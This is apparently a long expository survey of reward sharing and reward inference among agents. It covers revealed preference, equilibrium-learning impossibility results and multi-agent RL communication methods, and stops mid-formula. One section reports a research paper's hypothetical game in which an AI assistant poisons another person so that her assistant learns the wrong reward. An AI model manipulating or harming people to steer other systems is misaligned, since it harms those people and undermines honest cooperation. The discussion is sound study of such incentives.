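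Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no other arrangement would do better on average, if trade is voluntary and nobody subsidises it. Their proof uses the *revelation principle*: people can reach any equilibrium outcome of any procedure by reporting their private information directly, under rules that make honesty an equilibrium. Any limit on what honest reporting can achieve therefore applies to every procedure. In a related result, the economist Leonid Hurwicz showed in 1972 that no trading procedure can give every participant a strategy that is best whatever the others do, leave nobody worse off than before, and realise all the gains from trade (Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2018, *The Hurwicz Program, Past and Suggestions for the Future*).

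### Manipulated human feedback

An agent can also interfere with what others learn about *someone else's* reward. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* describes an invented game in which two people, each with an AI assistant, want different mixes of two vaccines. Each person knows what they want, but the assistants have to infer it from the people's actions, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Everyone can see everyone's actions. One assistant can poison the other assistant's user so that she gives no feedback. Her assistant then learns the wrong reward and makes different vaccines, which may suit the first assistant's user better.

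The proposed remedy is a *shared value prior*, where each assistant starts by assuming that all people have similar reward functions. The other user's choices are then evidence about what the assistant's own user wants, and poisoning the other user would destroy that evidence. The assistant still manipulates the other user if changing her action is worth more to it than seeing what she would have done otherwise.

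This incentive weakens over time, because an assistant that is almost certain what its own user wants has little left to learn from anyone else. One reader of the proposal therefore objected that the remedy is temporary at best. Another pointed out that an assistant surrounded by many people could learn enough from some of them and then manipulate the rest. The assumption may also be false, and an assistant would then draw wrong conclusions about its own user. The vaccine game illustrates how the remedy could work, but it is not an experiment.

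Manipulation also limits inverse modelling. If a manipulator can make its target behave in any way, and doesn't care which targets it steers towards which behaviour, an observer can learn nothing about the target's reward from the target's actions. The same is true if the observer doesn't know whether the target is acting freely. This result depends on the manipulator having complete control. If the manipulator were weaker, the observer could still learn something about the reward.

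### Competitors keep secrets

Honest disclosure can also leave an agent worse off. If Peter knew that Erika valued her piano at 0.3, he could offer 0.31 and keep nearly all the gain. A haulage firm that disclosed how much it would pay to avoid an hour's delay would give its suppliers a reason to charge that much. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) observe in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* that self-driving cars from different manufacturers have no reason to report their objectives to one another. Postlewaite and Schmeidler add that people may fear that the information will later be used against them, or simply value their privacy.

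Hurwicz made private information a starting point for the study of economic institutions. He separated the characteristics of the participants, such as their preferences and resources, from the procedure that turns their messages into an outcome. He then asked which outcomes a procedure could achieve if no participant needed to know the others' characteristics. Jordan (1982) gives a formal version. Let eᵢ be the characteristics of participant i, and let Mᵢ(eᵢ) be the set of messages that this participant would accept. A procedure is *privacy-preserving* if its final messages are exactly those in all of these sets:

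M(e) = M₁(e₁) ∩ M₂(e₂) ∩ … ∩ Mₙ(eₙ)

With a market price, nobody has to look at anyone else's costs or tastes. When someone proposes a price for bread, each baker compares it with their own costs, and each customer compares it with their own tastes.

Jordan's condition limits what participants must know about one another, but not how much they reveal. A procedure in which everyone announces their complete preferences meets it, since each participant only has to check their own entry. Postlewaite and Schmeidler therefore also compare procedures by what participants disclose. They describe two that lead to the same competitive market outcome. In one, a participant's equilibrium message includes their true preferences, and in the other it reveals only what they want to trade at the market price.

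Cryptography offers a stronger remedy. In *multiparty computation*, several parties calculate a result together without showing one another their inputs. *Innovative financial designs utilizing homomorphic encryption and multiparty computation* (2023) suggests that this could allow better economic mechanisms by removing some of the usual limits on the flow of information.

A simple version computes a total. Suppose three firms value an hour's delay at 5, 8 and 2. Each firm splits its value into three random pieces that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the other firms. The first splits 5 into 9, −7 and 3, the second splits 8 into 4, 6 and −2, and the third splits 2 into −5, 1 and 6, with the pieces listed in the order of the firms that end up holding them. Each firm then publishes the sum of the pieces it holds. These sums are 8, 0 and 7, which add up to the correct total of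 15, and no firm has seen another's value.

With only two firms, though, each could subtract its own number from the total to find the other's. The encryption also doesn't stop a firm from entering a false number, so the firms may still need payments that make honesty worthwhile.

### There may be no function to share

People often have no finished reward function to share. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets, one with a high chance of a small win and one with a low chance of a large win. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Later psychologists took such reversals as evidence that people partly construct their preferences while answering, and that the method of asking affects the result. A person who wanted to disclose a reward function would have to decide whether their choices or their prices reflected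 their real preferences.

This objection is strongest for unfamiliar decisions. Someone who merges onto the same motorway every morning may trade speed against safety consistently without being able to state the weights. Another driver only needs a function that fits how this person merges, and can estimate one even if it would not predict how the same person gambles. If a person's choices vary, the observer can use a range for each weight instead of a single value.

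Software trained by reinforcement learning may have no reward function to share once it is deployed. During training, a separate piece of code usually calculates the reward, and the training algorithm uses it to adjust a neural network. After training, the network takes in an observation and produces a probability for each action. It doesn't need the reward code to do this, so a deployed car could have a complete policy but no reward function to send to another agent.

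The developer may have kept the code and could publish it, but the training reward wouldn't necessarily predict what the network does. For example, Hu and colleagues' Hanabi agents all had the same reward but played badly with agents from other training runs because they had learned different conventions. A copy of the network would be more useful to a partner than the reward, since the partner could run it to see what it would do in any situation. But a company may not want to give away a network it is trying to sell.

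### The same world in different terms

A reward function takes states and actions as inputs, so an agent can use another agent's function only if it can supply those inputs. Suppose one car's function subtracts 4 whenever the gap to the car ahead is under ten metres. A second car records only whether there is a car ahead, so it can't evaluate the function, because its records don't distinguish a gap of eight metres from one of thirty. If it had data showing that half of all such gaps were under ten metres, it could subtract the average of 2, but the correct penalty would always be either 0 or 4.

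To use the first car's reward function R, the second car needs a translation φ from its own states to the first car's, so that it can calculate R(φ(s)) instead of R(s). When several of the first car's states correspond to one of the second's, no translation can recover the missing distinction. The second car would need another sensor, or would have to query the first car about each situation as it arises. Even cars with identical sensors can represent the same situation differently if they learned their internal descriptions separately. The seventeenth number in one network's description might track the distance to the kerb, while the seventeenth in the other's does not track any particular quantity.

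This is often the easiest obstacle to remove, because engineers can define rewards in terms of events that every agent recognises, such as a delivery or a collision. In the games of Mohamed and colleagues, each agent's observation has the same layout, centred on that agent, so an agent can apply a function it learned from its own position to another agent's position. Agents from different makers would need a common standard that covers everything the makers care about.

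### Rewards have no common scale

Suppose A and B disclose their rewards honestly and agree on what the options are. A values X at 1 and Y at 0. B values X at 0 and Y at 0.8. They decide to pick the option with the larger total reward.

| | A's reward | B's reward | Total | B's reward, doubled | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Y** | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

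With the original numbers they choose X, and with B's numbers doubled they choose Y. B behaves the same either way, because it prefers Y to X and multiplying all its rewards by the same positive number never changes which policy is best for it. An observer therefore cannot tell from B's choices which of the two columns is right. This is true even if B's choices are noisy. In the usual models, an agent makes fewer mistakes when its rewards are larger relative to its noise, so an observer can estimate only the ratio of rewards to noise.

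This does not affect prediction, since both columns predict the same behaviour. The scale matters when someone adds rewards together, as a planner does when maximising a group's total reward, or when an agent wants to know how much a favour would be worth to another agent.

The economist Lionel Robbins doubted that there was any scientific way to make such comparisons. In the 1930s he argued that observation and introspection can show how a person ranks things, but not whether one person's satisfaction is greater than another's. He told the story of a Brahmin who rejected Bentham's utilitarianism, saying he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy for the Brahmin and preferred to treat people as equally capable of satisfaction, but he thought this was an ethical assumption, which no observation could prove.

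In his 1955 reply, John Harsanyi assumed that each member of a group, and the group as a whole, has preferences that obey the standard axioms of expected utility, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. He proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The theorem doesn't supply the weights, so Harsanyi relied on people's ability to imagine being someone else, with that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. He thought people could compare utilities this way because their underlying psychology is similar, after allowing for differences in taste and upbringing.

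Harsanyi's answer explains how people make these comparisons every day, such as when they decide which child needs the last plaster. It is less convincing when two careful observers imagine the same person's feelings differently, and it helps little in comparing two programs whose designers chose the units of reward for convenience.

A group can also pick a rule that doesn't depend on the units. One such rule rescales each agent's rewards so that its best option scores 1 and its worst scores 0. In the example, X and Y then tie at 1 each, though adding a third option can break the tie by changing someone's best or worst score. Another is John Nash's bargaining solution of 1950, which maximizes the product of the agents' gains instead of their sum. Suppose A and B get nothing if they fail to agree, and can choose X with probability p and Y otherwise. A's expected reward is then p and B's is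 0.8(1 − p). The product is largest at p = 0.5, and doubling B's numbers doubles every product without moving the maximum. Both rules give an answer without establishing who would benefit more.

### What agents can exchange instead

Agents can often manage without knowing each other's reward functions. They may only need to know what another agent has seen, what it wants them to do, or what it is about to do.

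*Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida and Taniguchi, 2025) trains agents to describe their observations whether or not they gain by it. Rewards train only the agents' actions. Each agent turns what it sees into a message and also tries to reconstruct what it saw from everyone's messages together. As it gets better at this, its own messages become more informative.

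In one experiment, two agents each had to choose left or right. A correct choice earned 1 and a wrong one lost 0.1. Only one agent could see the answer, and it had nothing to gain from sharing it. Together, the agents would earn 1.45 on average if the other agent guessed, and 2 if it knew the answer. Agents that learned to send messages by trial and error, as if messages were ordinary actions, did no better than agents without messages. Agents trained with the new method earned close to 2.

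A second experiment used a four-by-four grid with a buried reward. One agent could see the reward's location but never received any reward itself, and the other had to find it. Over ten training runs, the new method again clearly outperformed using no messages or ordinary learned messages. When Yoshida and Taniguchi replaced the trained agents' messages with random ones, performance dropped sharply, so the agents were using the messages. The method solves the problem of an indifferent sender. Yoshida and Taniguchi assume that the agents are not direct competitors, and a competitor could train its agent to send something else.

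In *Achieving Collective Welfare in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Suggestion Sharing* (Jin, Wei and Montana, 2024), each agent learns a policy for itself and a policy it would like each of the others to follow. It sends the others these suggested actions. Training rewards each agent for its own success but penalises it for departing from what the others suggest, so the others' interests influence it without any agent disclosing its rewards.

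One of the four test environments was a hunting game structured as a prisoner's dilemma. With two agents, each loses 1 if both approach the prey and 3 if neither does. If only one approaches, it loses 4 and the other loses nothing. Each agent does better by staying away, whatever the other does, but agents that exchanged suggestions learned to approach together almost every time. Across the four environments, with five training runs each, the method roughly matched or outperformed methods in which agents share value estimates or policy parameters. Without the penalties, performance fell substantially.

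The method's privacy is limited because agents also send their neighbours the probabilities of their own actions in the situations they have met, and an observer might infer their rewards from these. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no formal privacy guarantee and assume honest suggestions. An agent might well do better by exaggerating what it wanted from others, as the branch manager would.

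**Executable commitments.** Two agents with the same goal may only need to settle who does what. In *GenCoord*, Zhu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) designed a protocol for pairs of language-model agents in the video game Minecraft. Each message lists the steps the sender will take and the steps it wants its partner to take afterwards. In one task, the first agent knows that someone has ordered a crafting table, and the second knows which of them is supposed to build it. If the second agent is the builder, the first should hand over planks. Otherwise, it should hand over a finished table. Once the two plans fit together, they become a commitment, and the software checks that the sender has delivered the items before the partner has to do its share of the work.

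Small models running on a local computer completed all 128 test tasks, whether they used this compact format or free-form conversation. The compact messages used 76 bytes per task, compared with 1,061 for conversation, and the agents typically reached a commitment in 2.3 seconds instead of 7.1. Committing to several steps at a time raised success on unfamiliar types of task from 91.3 to 98.1 per cent.

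However, agents can keep their commitments and still do the wrong thing. When Zhu and colleagues deliberately gave agents the wrong feedback about who should build the table, the agents formed 403 commitments and kept every one, but none of the 480 trials met the original requirements. Both agents wanted the task done and kept only facts about it private. The protocol makes a partner's next actions easy to predict, but it gives an agent with different aims no reason to propose a fair division of work. The tests also used only two agents, reliable messages and a world that didn't change unexpectedly.

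**Social preferences without others' rewards.** An agent can also take others' welfare into account without any messages. Mohamed and colleagues had each agent learn a model of its own reward and apply it to what it saw happen to the others, to estimate what it would have earned in their position. Each agent then treated these estimates as the others' rewards, for instance by valuing the others' average success or by penalizing inequality. Unlike Harsanyi's observer, who imagines being in another person's position with that person's tastes, these agents keep their own.

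The method was tested in three games, with eight new training runs for each version after tuning. In the five-agent escape game, at least three agents had to pull a lever, for a reward of −1 each, so that the others could leave through a door for a reward of 10 each. Ordinary self-interested learners never learned to pull the lever and earned nothing. The best agents using their own reward models earned a combined reward of 17, the maximum, as did agents that could see everyone's true rewards.

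In the second game, some of the five agents had to clean a river, for no reward, so that apples would grow for everyone. The most productive agents could see the others' true rewards and valued their average success. They collected about 1,530 apples, but the poorest agent got none, and two agents did 96 per cent of the cleaning. Inequality-averse agents with only their own reward models collected about 12 per cent fewer apples, but split both the cleaning and the apples about equally. In the third game, agents had to leave enough apples for the trees to recover. The best of these agents collected twice as many apples as self-interested learners, but agents with access to true rewards collected even more.

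The method worked less reliably when agents could see only a fifteen-by-fifteen window around themselves. Cooperation collapsed among the inequality-averse agents, although their estimates of immediate reward were as accurate as before. These agents also used a forecast of how well each agent would do later, which became misleading when agents could see different parts of the map. Agents that valued others' average success and used the estimates only to adjust their policy updates continued to cooperate.

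In most of these tests, all the agents had the same reward function, so an agent's model of its own reward was also a model of everyone else's. Mohamed and colleagues then let two of the five river agents value each apple at 2 instead of 1. The agents still shared the apples more evenly than agents that could see the true rewards, with a similar total. But with either method, the two high-value agents ate about as many apples as the others, so the others did not give up apples to them. Whether they should have depends on whether the two agents really gain twice as much from an apple or only measure the same gain in smaller units.

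## What agents can learn when each knows only its own payoffs

Two cars that never exchange messages can still watch each other merge every day. But if each knows only its own rewards, they may never learn to predict each other or reach a Nash equilibrium, even if each sees everything the other does. Game theorists have proved that no learning method guarantees either outcome in every game, though the proofs rest on assumptions that many everyday situations do not meet.

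### Matching pennies with unknown prizes

In matching pennies, A and B each turn a coin to heads or tails at the same moment. A wins a dollar from B if the coins match and loses a dollar to B if they don't. In the only Nash equilibrium, each chooses heads with probability 1/2. Each can then correctly predict the probability that the other chooses heads, but not the other's next coin, so a good prediction here means only getting that probability right.

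In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young (2001) replaced the dollars with treats. Each player knows how much they like each treat and how much they mind buying one, but doesn't know either of these things about the other player.

| | B plays heads | B plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays heads** | B buys A an ice cream cone | A buys B a coke |
| **A plays tails** | A buys B a bag of chips | B buys A a milkshake |

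They play once a day, and for now each cares only about that day's treat. Suppose B has been alternating and A predicts that B will play tails today. A then plays tails for certain, to get the milkshake. If B is a good predictor, she foresees this and plays heads to get the chips, so A's prediction is wrong. One player's prediction will be wrong whenever both are sure what to do, because one of them would have done better with the other side of the coin. Both can predict well only if at least one is randomising.

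A rational player randomises only if heads and tails are worth the same to her. Say B predicts that A will play heads with probability 0.48. Let a coke be worth 1 to B, buying either treat −1, and a bag of chips v. Heads is then worth 0.52v − 0.48 to her and tails is worth −0.04, so she is indifferent only if v is exactly 11/13. If v is slightly higher, she plays heads for certain, and if it is slightly lower, she plays tails for certain.

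B can base her prediction only on her initial beliefs and on what both players have done so far. After any given number of days, there are finitely many possible histories of play, so only finitely many values of v could make her indifferent that day. Her actual liking for chips could be any number in some range, so the probability that it is one of those values is zero. Therefore, every day, at least one player makes a bad prediction.

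The economist James Jordan used this kind of argument in 1993 for players who ignore the future. Foster and Young extended it to players who plan ahead. Their theorem starts with a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, in which every Nash equilibrium gives every action a positive probability. Before play begins, chance adds a small amount to each payoff. Both players know the distribution of these amounts, but each sees only their own payoffs. They then play for ever, maximising their expected discounted rewards, and may use any rule to form predictions from the actions they observe. A player "learns to predict" if the average squared error of their predicted probabilities goes to zero, so occasional mistakes don't count as failure. If the added amounts are small enough, then for almost all payoffs it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict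 the other and that play does not come close to Nash equilibrium.

The proof is by contradiction. If both players did learn, then at some point both would be very likely to predict well for each of the next m rounds. Because the game is nearly zero-sum, their expected rewards from then on would add up to almost zero. Each can secure almost zero by tossing a coin, so neither can expect much more than zero. But if A were nearly certain to play heads in one of these rounds, B could predict this, win that round and toss a coin ever after, which would give her more. Both must therefore randomise in all m rounds. A player will do this only if m rounds of heads are exactly as good for that player as m rounds of tails, when each is followed by the best available play. For large m, almost no payoffs satisfy this condition.

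The proof assumes that players always choose the better action, however small the difference, so it does not cover people who sometimes choose a slightly worse one. An outsider could also still find regularities in the play. For example, if both players of matching pennies use fictitious play, their long-run frequencies of heads approach the equilibrium, although neither predicts the other's next move well. Foster and Young extend the result to every finite game by drawing the added amounts from a normal distribution, but this version shows only that learning fails with some positive probability. That probability may be very small, because it depends on the draws turning the game into something like matching pennies.

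Young (2007), in *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning*, traces the difficulty to a feedback loop in which "the act of learning changes the thing to be learned". When agent A acts on what she has learned about agent B, B sees this and may change his behaviour in response.

### A grain of truth

Kalai and Lehrer (1993) had earlier proved a seemingly opposite result in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*. In their model, each player knows its own payoffs and starts with beliefs about the others' strategies. A strategy is a complete plan for what to do after every possible history. Suppose each player's beliefs give some positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use. If the players update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and choose best responses, they learn to predict the future course of play, and play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium.

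Suppose A thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that B always plays heads and a 99 per cent chance that B tosses a fair coin. If B does always play heads, then after ten rounds A will put the chance of that strategy at 91 per cent, because a fair coin has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of landing heads ten times in a row. In the same way, strategies whose predictions keep differing from those of B's true strategy lose probability, until A's predictions are close to those of the true strategy. The players learn only about situations that arise in play, and may stay wrong about how the other would react to a move that nobody makes.

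Economists call this condition on beliefs a *grain of truth*. It can easily fail in the game with the treats. If each player believes that the other chooses by tossing a weighted coin and tries to estimate the weight, each will find one side slightly better on any given day and play it with certainty. Neither is tossing a coin, so both have given zero probability to what the other is doing.

Agents also cannot hold beliefs broad enough to cover every strategy an opponent might use. Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that in many repeated games, players with suitably open-minded beliefs will each choose a strategy that the other was certain would not occur. Nachbar points out that for any prediction rule, there is an opponent who plays heads whenever the rule gives heads a probability of one half or less, and tails otherwise. The rule is then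 wrong by at least one half in every round.

A narrower set of beliefs creates a different problem, because the players' best responses may fall outside it. In one of Nachbar's examples, the players of matching pennies each give some probability to three strategies: always heads, always tails and tossing a fair coin. They could learn to predict any of these, but both have best responses that are not among the three. A, who wants to match, can play either side on the first day and then repeat B's first-day choice every day after. B can also play either side on the first day, and then play the opposite of A's first-day choice.

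Suppose both open with heads. From the second day on, A always plays heads and B always plays tails, so A loses every time. B correctly concludes that A always plays heads. A has seen B play heads once and then only tails, which rules out both always playing heads and always playing tails. He therefore concludes that B is tossing a coin and sees no reason to change.

Nachbar's theorem covers any set of strategies that is *neutral*. Roughly, the set must not depend on the payoffs, must be symmetric across players and actions, and must include trivial variants of its members, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped. If it contains a strategy that randomises, it must also contain a version that doesn't. In matching pennies and many other games, no beliefs let both players learn to predict every strategy in such a set and also find a best response inside it. For any non-random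 plan of A's, B has a simple counter-plan that beats it every day. A would choose the plan only if he were so sure B wouldn't use the counter-plan that he could not learn to predict it, but the counter-plan is in the set because the set is neutral. Adding more complicated strategies doesn't help, because the best response to the larger set is even more complicated.

Nachbar claims only that learning can fail and doesn't estimate how often. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2005) extended the result to a large class of repeated games. Norman (2022) replies in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* that players need to be able to learn only the optimal strategies, not every strategy in the set. Under this weaker requirement, rational players can learn to reach equilibrium in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games. This matters for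 agents who want to cooperate, because they often play coordination games.

### Uncoupled dynamics

Learning can fail even when the players, unlike those above, are not trying to outguess each other. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) proved an impossibility result that assumes nothing about rationality. Their players adjust their behaviour continuously by a fixed rule, which may be shrewd, foolish or even designed to help the others.

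Let xᵢ be the probability that player i chooses the first of two actions, x the list of everyone's probabilities, and uᵢ the player's payoff function. A dynamic is *uncoupled* if it has the form

dxᵢ/dt = Fᵢ(x; uᵢ)

A player's speed of adjustment can depend on what everyone is doing and on the player's own payoffs, but not on anyone else's. Fictitious play and most other familiar learning rules meet this condition. A rule that moves players straight towards the equilibrium does not, because they would need everybody's payoffs to find it.

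Hart and Mas-Colell show that no uncoupled dynamic always leads to Nash equilibrium, even in games that have only one. One of their two proofs uses a game that Jordan invented. Three players sit in a circle and each wants to choose differently from the next, so player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. Player i earns aᵢ for choosing the first action when the next player chooses the second, 1 for the reverse, and 0 for matching. Player i is indifferent when

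aᵢ(1 − xᵢ₊₁) = xᵢ₊₁, or xᵢ₊₁ = aᵢ/(1 + aᵢ)

Each player's equilibrium probability therefore depends on another player's payoff, and player 1's depends only on a₃. In the original game every aᵢ is 1, and in the only equilibrium every player chooses the first action with probability 0.5.

Suppose that some uncoupled dynamic always converges to equilibrium. If a₃ rises to 13/12, the equilibrium moves to (0.52, 0.5, 0.5), and player 1 must be at rest there. But player 1's payoffs are the same as in the original game. Since the dynamic is uncoupled, player 1 must also be at rest at that point in the original game, where it is not an equilibrium. The same argument works for every probability close to 0.5. So if player 1 drifts slightly away from 0.5 while the others stay there, the dynamic does not move player 1 back.

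At the original equilibrium, ∂F₁/∂x₁ is zero, and by the same reasoning so are ∂F₂/∂x₂ and ∂F₃/∂x₃. These three numbers form the diagonal of the *Jacobian*, a table of how each player's speed responds to a small change in each probability. Their sum, the *trace*, is therefore zero, and it equals the sum of the Jacobian's three eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue describes a kind of small disturbance, which dies away if the eigenvalue's real part is negative and grows if it is positive. Stability in the sense that Hart and Mas-Colell require needs all three real parts to be negative, which is impossible because they add up to zero.

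Each player's speed can depend only on the next player's probability. If the coefficients of this dependence are c, d and e, the eigenvalues are the three cube roots of cde. For example, if each player moves away from the next player's choice, with c, d and e all equal to −1, the eigenvalues are −1 and 0.5 ± 0.87i. The players then spiral outwards from the equilibrium after almost any small disturbance.

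Hart and Mas-Colell's proof does not depend on the players' motives, so the obstacle to reaching equilibrium is that players lack information about one another's payoffs. Aumann and Brandenburger showed that rational players who know their own payoffs and one another's actions are in equilibrium. But knowing these things at every moment does not guarantee that players will reach an equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell's result is limited to smooth rules that depend only on current behaviour, with no memory and no random experiments.

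### How much the players would have to communicate

Players could make up for the missing information by communicating, either in messages or through their actions. *The Communication Complexity of Uncoupled Nash Equilibrium Procedures* (Hart and Mansour, 2007) shows that with n players and two actions each, finding an equilibrium in which no player randomises, or establishing that there is none, can take at least 2 to the power n bits. For thirty players this is more than a billion bits, or about 36 million rounds if they communicate only through their actions, with one bit each per round.

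The proof uses a problem from computer science in which two people each hold a private selection from a list of K items and want to know whether they have any item in common. In the worst case, they must exchange at least K bits to find out. Hart and Mansour turn this into a game by dividing the players into two teams and giving each team a private list of favourite outcomes, where an outcome specifies what every player does. If the outcome is on a team's list, each member gets 2. Otherwise, two members of the team play matching pennies against each other for a payoff of 1, and the rest get 0. An outcome on both lists is an equilibrium because everyone gets the maximum. At any other outcome, somebody is losing at matching pennies and would gain by switching. Finding an equilibrium therefore reveals whether the two lists overlap, and K is the number of possible outcomes, which is 2 to the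 power n.

Hart and Mansour also proved exponential lower bounds on the communication needed to find mixed equilibria, and they found a probability distribution over games for which finding a pure equilibrium takes exponential communication on average. These bounds hold even if everyone is honest and wants to find the equilibrium. They are a serious obstacle only in large groups without much structure. Two drivers with two actions each, for example, have only four outcomes to discuss.

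### Partners who adapt

A learner that knows the payoffs may still fail because its partner is learning. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, study a learner, Alice, who knows her payoffs but not the strategy of her partner, Bob. In one of their games, Alice's payoffs are as follows.

| | Bob plays 1 | Bob plays 2 | Bob plays 3 |
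|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice plays 1** | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Alice plays 2** | 0 | 2 | 1 |

One possible Bob plays 1 until Alice first plays 2, then plays 3 for ever. Another plays 2 until she first plays 1, then plays 3 for ever. Alice could get 2 in every round from either if she knew which one she faced. But her first move may put that payoff permanently out of reach, so the best average she can guarantee is 1.5, by choosing one action at random and keeping to it.

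Loftin and Oliehoek then consider only forgiving partners. With such a partner, Alice can switch permanently to one action at any time and get the same long-run average payoff as if she had played it from the start. Even so, for every learning algorithm there is some forgiving partner with whom it does worse than always playing the best single action. In a game where Alice gets 1 for matching Bob's choice among N actions and 0 otherwise, her average can fall short by about ½((N − 2)/N)², which is 0.32 for ten actions.

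In the proof, Bob knows Alice's algorithm. If she is sure to settle on one action eventually, he plays at random until she almost certainly has. After that he rewards only the action she was least likely to settle on, so she usually continues to match him one time in N. If she never stops exploring, Bob works out how long she is likely to stay with each action and plays at random until just after that time, so she nearly always switches before he would have joined her. If her algorithm may do either, Bob uses whichever strategy hurts her more.

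Even a partner who learns in an ordinary way can take longer and longer to respond to a change. If Bob uses fictitious play in the game above and Alice has played action 1 a hundred times, she has to play action 2 over a hundred times before he follows her. An algorithm that tries each action for a fixed number of rounds could therefore give up on a good one too early.

Still, the theorem depends on a Bob designed to defeat one particular algorithm, and in some cases no computer program could carry out his strategy. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether a program could learn to cooperate with every forgiving partner that is itself a program. They suggest assuming that a partner adapts only when it has reason to expect some benefit. Under that assumption, a Bob who was sure Alice would play 1 would play 1 without adding a threat, because the threat would complicate his strategy and gain him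 nothing.

### Where learning succeeds

These theorems rule out methods that would work in every game or with every partner, and their proofs use games and partners chosen to defeat the learner. They don't show that prediction must fail in ordinary cases. A player of matching pennies loses by being predictable, but two drivers choosing which side of the road to drive on both gain from it, so a correct prediction gives neither a reason to change. In the merging game, the speed driver goes no matter what the other car does, and a safety driver could learn this from a few merges without knowing the speed driver's reward function.

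Players who know only their own payoffs can also reach a *correlated equilibrium* in every game. In this equilibrium, each player receives a private recommendation, the recommendations may depend on each other, and nobody gains by disobeying. For example, suppose a traffic light at the merge tells one of two safety drivers to go and the other to yield, and each is told to go half the time. A driver told to yield expects the other to go, so he gets 0.4 by yielding and −3 by going. A driver told to go expects the other to yield, so he gets 1 by going and 0 by yielding. Each driver averages 0.7, compared with 0.09 in the mixed Nash equilibrium.

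Players can learn to coordinate without an actual light by using *regret matching*, which Talebi (2013) describes in *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays*. Each player looks back at every round in which they chose their latest action and calculates how much more they would have earned with each alternative. They switch to an alternative with a probability proportional to its average gain, if it has one, and otherwise repeat their latest action. For example, a safety driver who has gone ten times, three of them when the other car also went, has earned −2. Yielding in those ten rounds would have earned 1.2, so the driver becomes somewhat more likely to yield. If everyone follows this rule, the long-run frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of correlated equilibria, even though no player predicts another. Behaviour can remain unstable over shorter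 periods, as Talebi's simulation of matching pennies shows, so the rule doesn't make a partner's next move easy to predict.

Correlated equilibrium also takes much less communication to reach. Hart and Mansour show that the amount required grows only polynomially with the number of players, even though the payoff functions are as large as before. Hart and Mas-Colell suggest, not quite seriously, a law of conservation of coordination, under which there must be some coordination either in the equilibrium or in the process of reaching it.

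Players can also reach a Nash equilibrium if they remember recent play and sometimes choose at random. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, give a rule that uses only the last two rounds. If no player changed action between those rounds, and a player's own action was a best response to the others, that player repeats it. Otherwise, the player chooses at random. Once the players choose the same equilibrium twice in a row, they stay there, while play eventually moves away from any other pattern. If the game has a pure equilibrium, meaning one without randomisation, the players reach one with probability 1.

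Remembering only one round is not generally enough for players to reach an equilibrium. A player making a best response must keep its current action, because the current actions might be the only equilibrium, depending on the others' unknown payoffs. In some games this keeps the players from ever reaching the true equilibrium. If players remember two rounds, they can treat a repeated set of actions as a signal for everyone to test those actions as a possible equilibrium at the same time. With longer memory, similar rules can approximate mixed equilibria.

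These players are not rational in Foster and Young's sense, since they often choose at random between actions they could tell apart. The search can also be very slow. When twenty players each choose at random between two actions, they have about a one in a million chance of hitting a particular equilibrium, and they have to hit it twice in a row.

The 2003 result does not hold for some families of games, even when players do not search randomly. If two players know that they have a common reward, or that their game is zero-sum, each can work out the other's payoffs from its own, and some uncoupled dynamics always converge to Nash equilibria in these games. A common reward does not guarantee a good equilibrium, since the two warehouse robots could still settle on going right. It also does not remove the difficulty that Loftin and Oliehoek identified, because a partner with the same reward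 may still adapt in ways that cannot be predicted from its reward function.

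## Inferring one agent's reward from its behaviour

Inverse modelling is easiest to understand with a single agent, such as a shopper or a commuter, whose surroundings do not adapt to it. Even then, the agent's behaviour usually fits more than one reward function. How much this matters depends on whether the observer wants to predict the agent in familiar conditions, predict it in new ones, or find out what it wants.

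### Two shopping baskets

Economists began by inferring preferences from purchases, as in Samuelson's theory of revealed preference. Suppose Ana and Ben buy only bread and milk. On Monday a loaf costs 1 euro and a litre of milk costs 2 euros, and on Tuesday the prices are swapped. Each buys a bread basket (four loaves and one litre) on one day and a milk basket (one loaf and four litres) on the other.

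| | Cost of the bread basket | Cost of the milk basket | Ana buys | Ben buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Monday** | 6 | 9 | Bread basket | Milk basket |
| **Tuesday** | 9 | 6 | Milk basket | Bread basket |

Ana's purchases are consistent, because on each day the other basket cost more than she spent. Ben's purchases are inconsistent. On Monday he spent 9 euros on the milk basket when he could have bought the bread basket and 3 euros' worth of extra food, so he seems to prefer the milk basket. On Tuesday he seems to prefer the bread basket, for the same reason. If he always prefers more food to less, no fixed utility function can explain both purchases.

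In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that looking for cycles is enough to test whether a finite list of purchases fits an increasing utility function. In a cycle, a shopper chooses basket 1 when basket 2 was affordable, basket 2 when basket 3 was affordable, and so on back to basket 1, and at least one rejected basket was strictly cheaper than the one chosen instead. No increasing utility function can make every purchase in such a list the best the shopper could afford, but if the list has no cycle, some continuous, increasing and concave function does.

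The theorem also gives a way to calculate the function. The observer looks for a utility level u for each basket, and a positive number λ for each purchase that converts euros into utility, so that for every pair of purchases i and j

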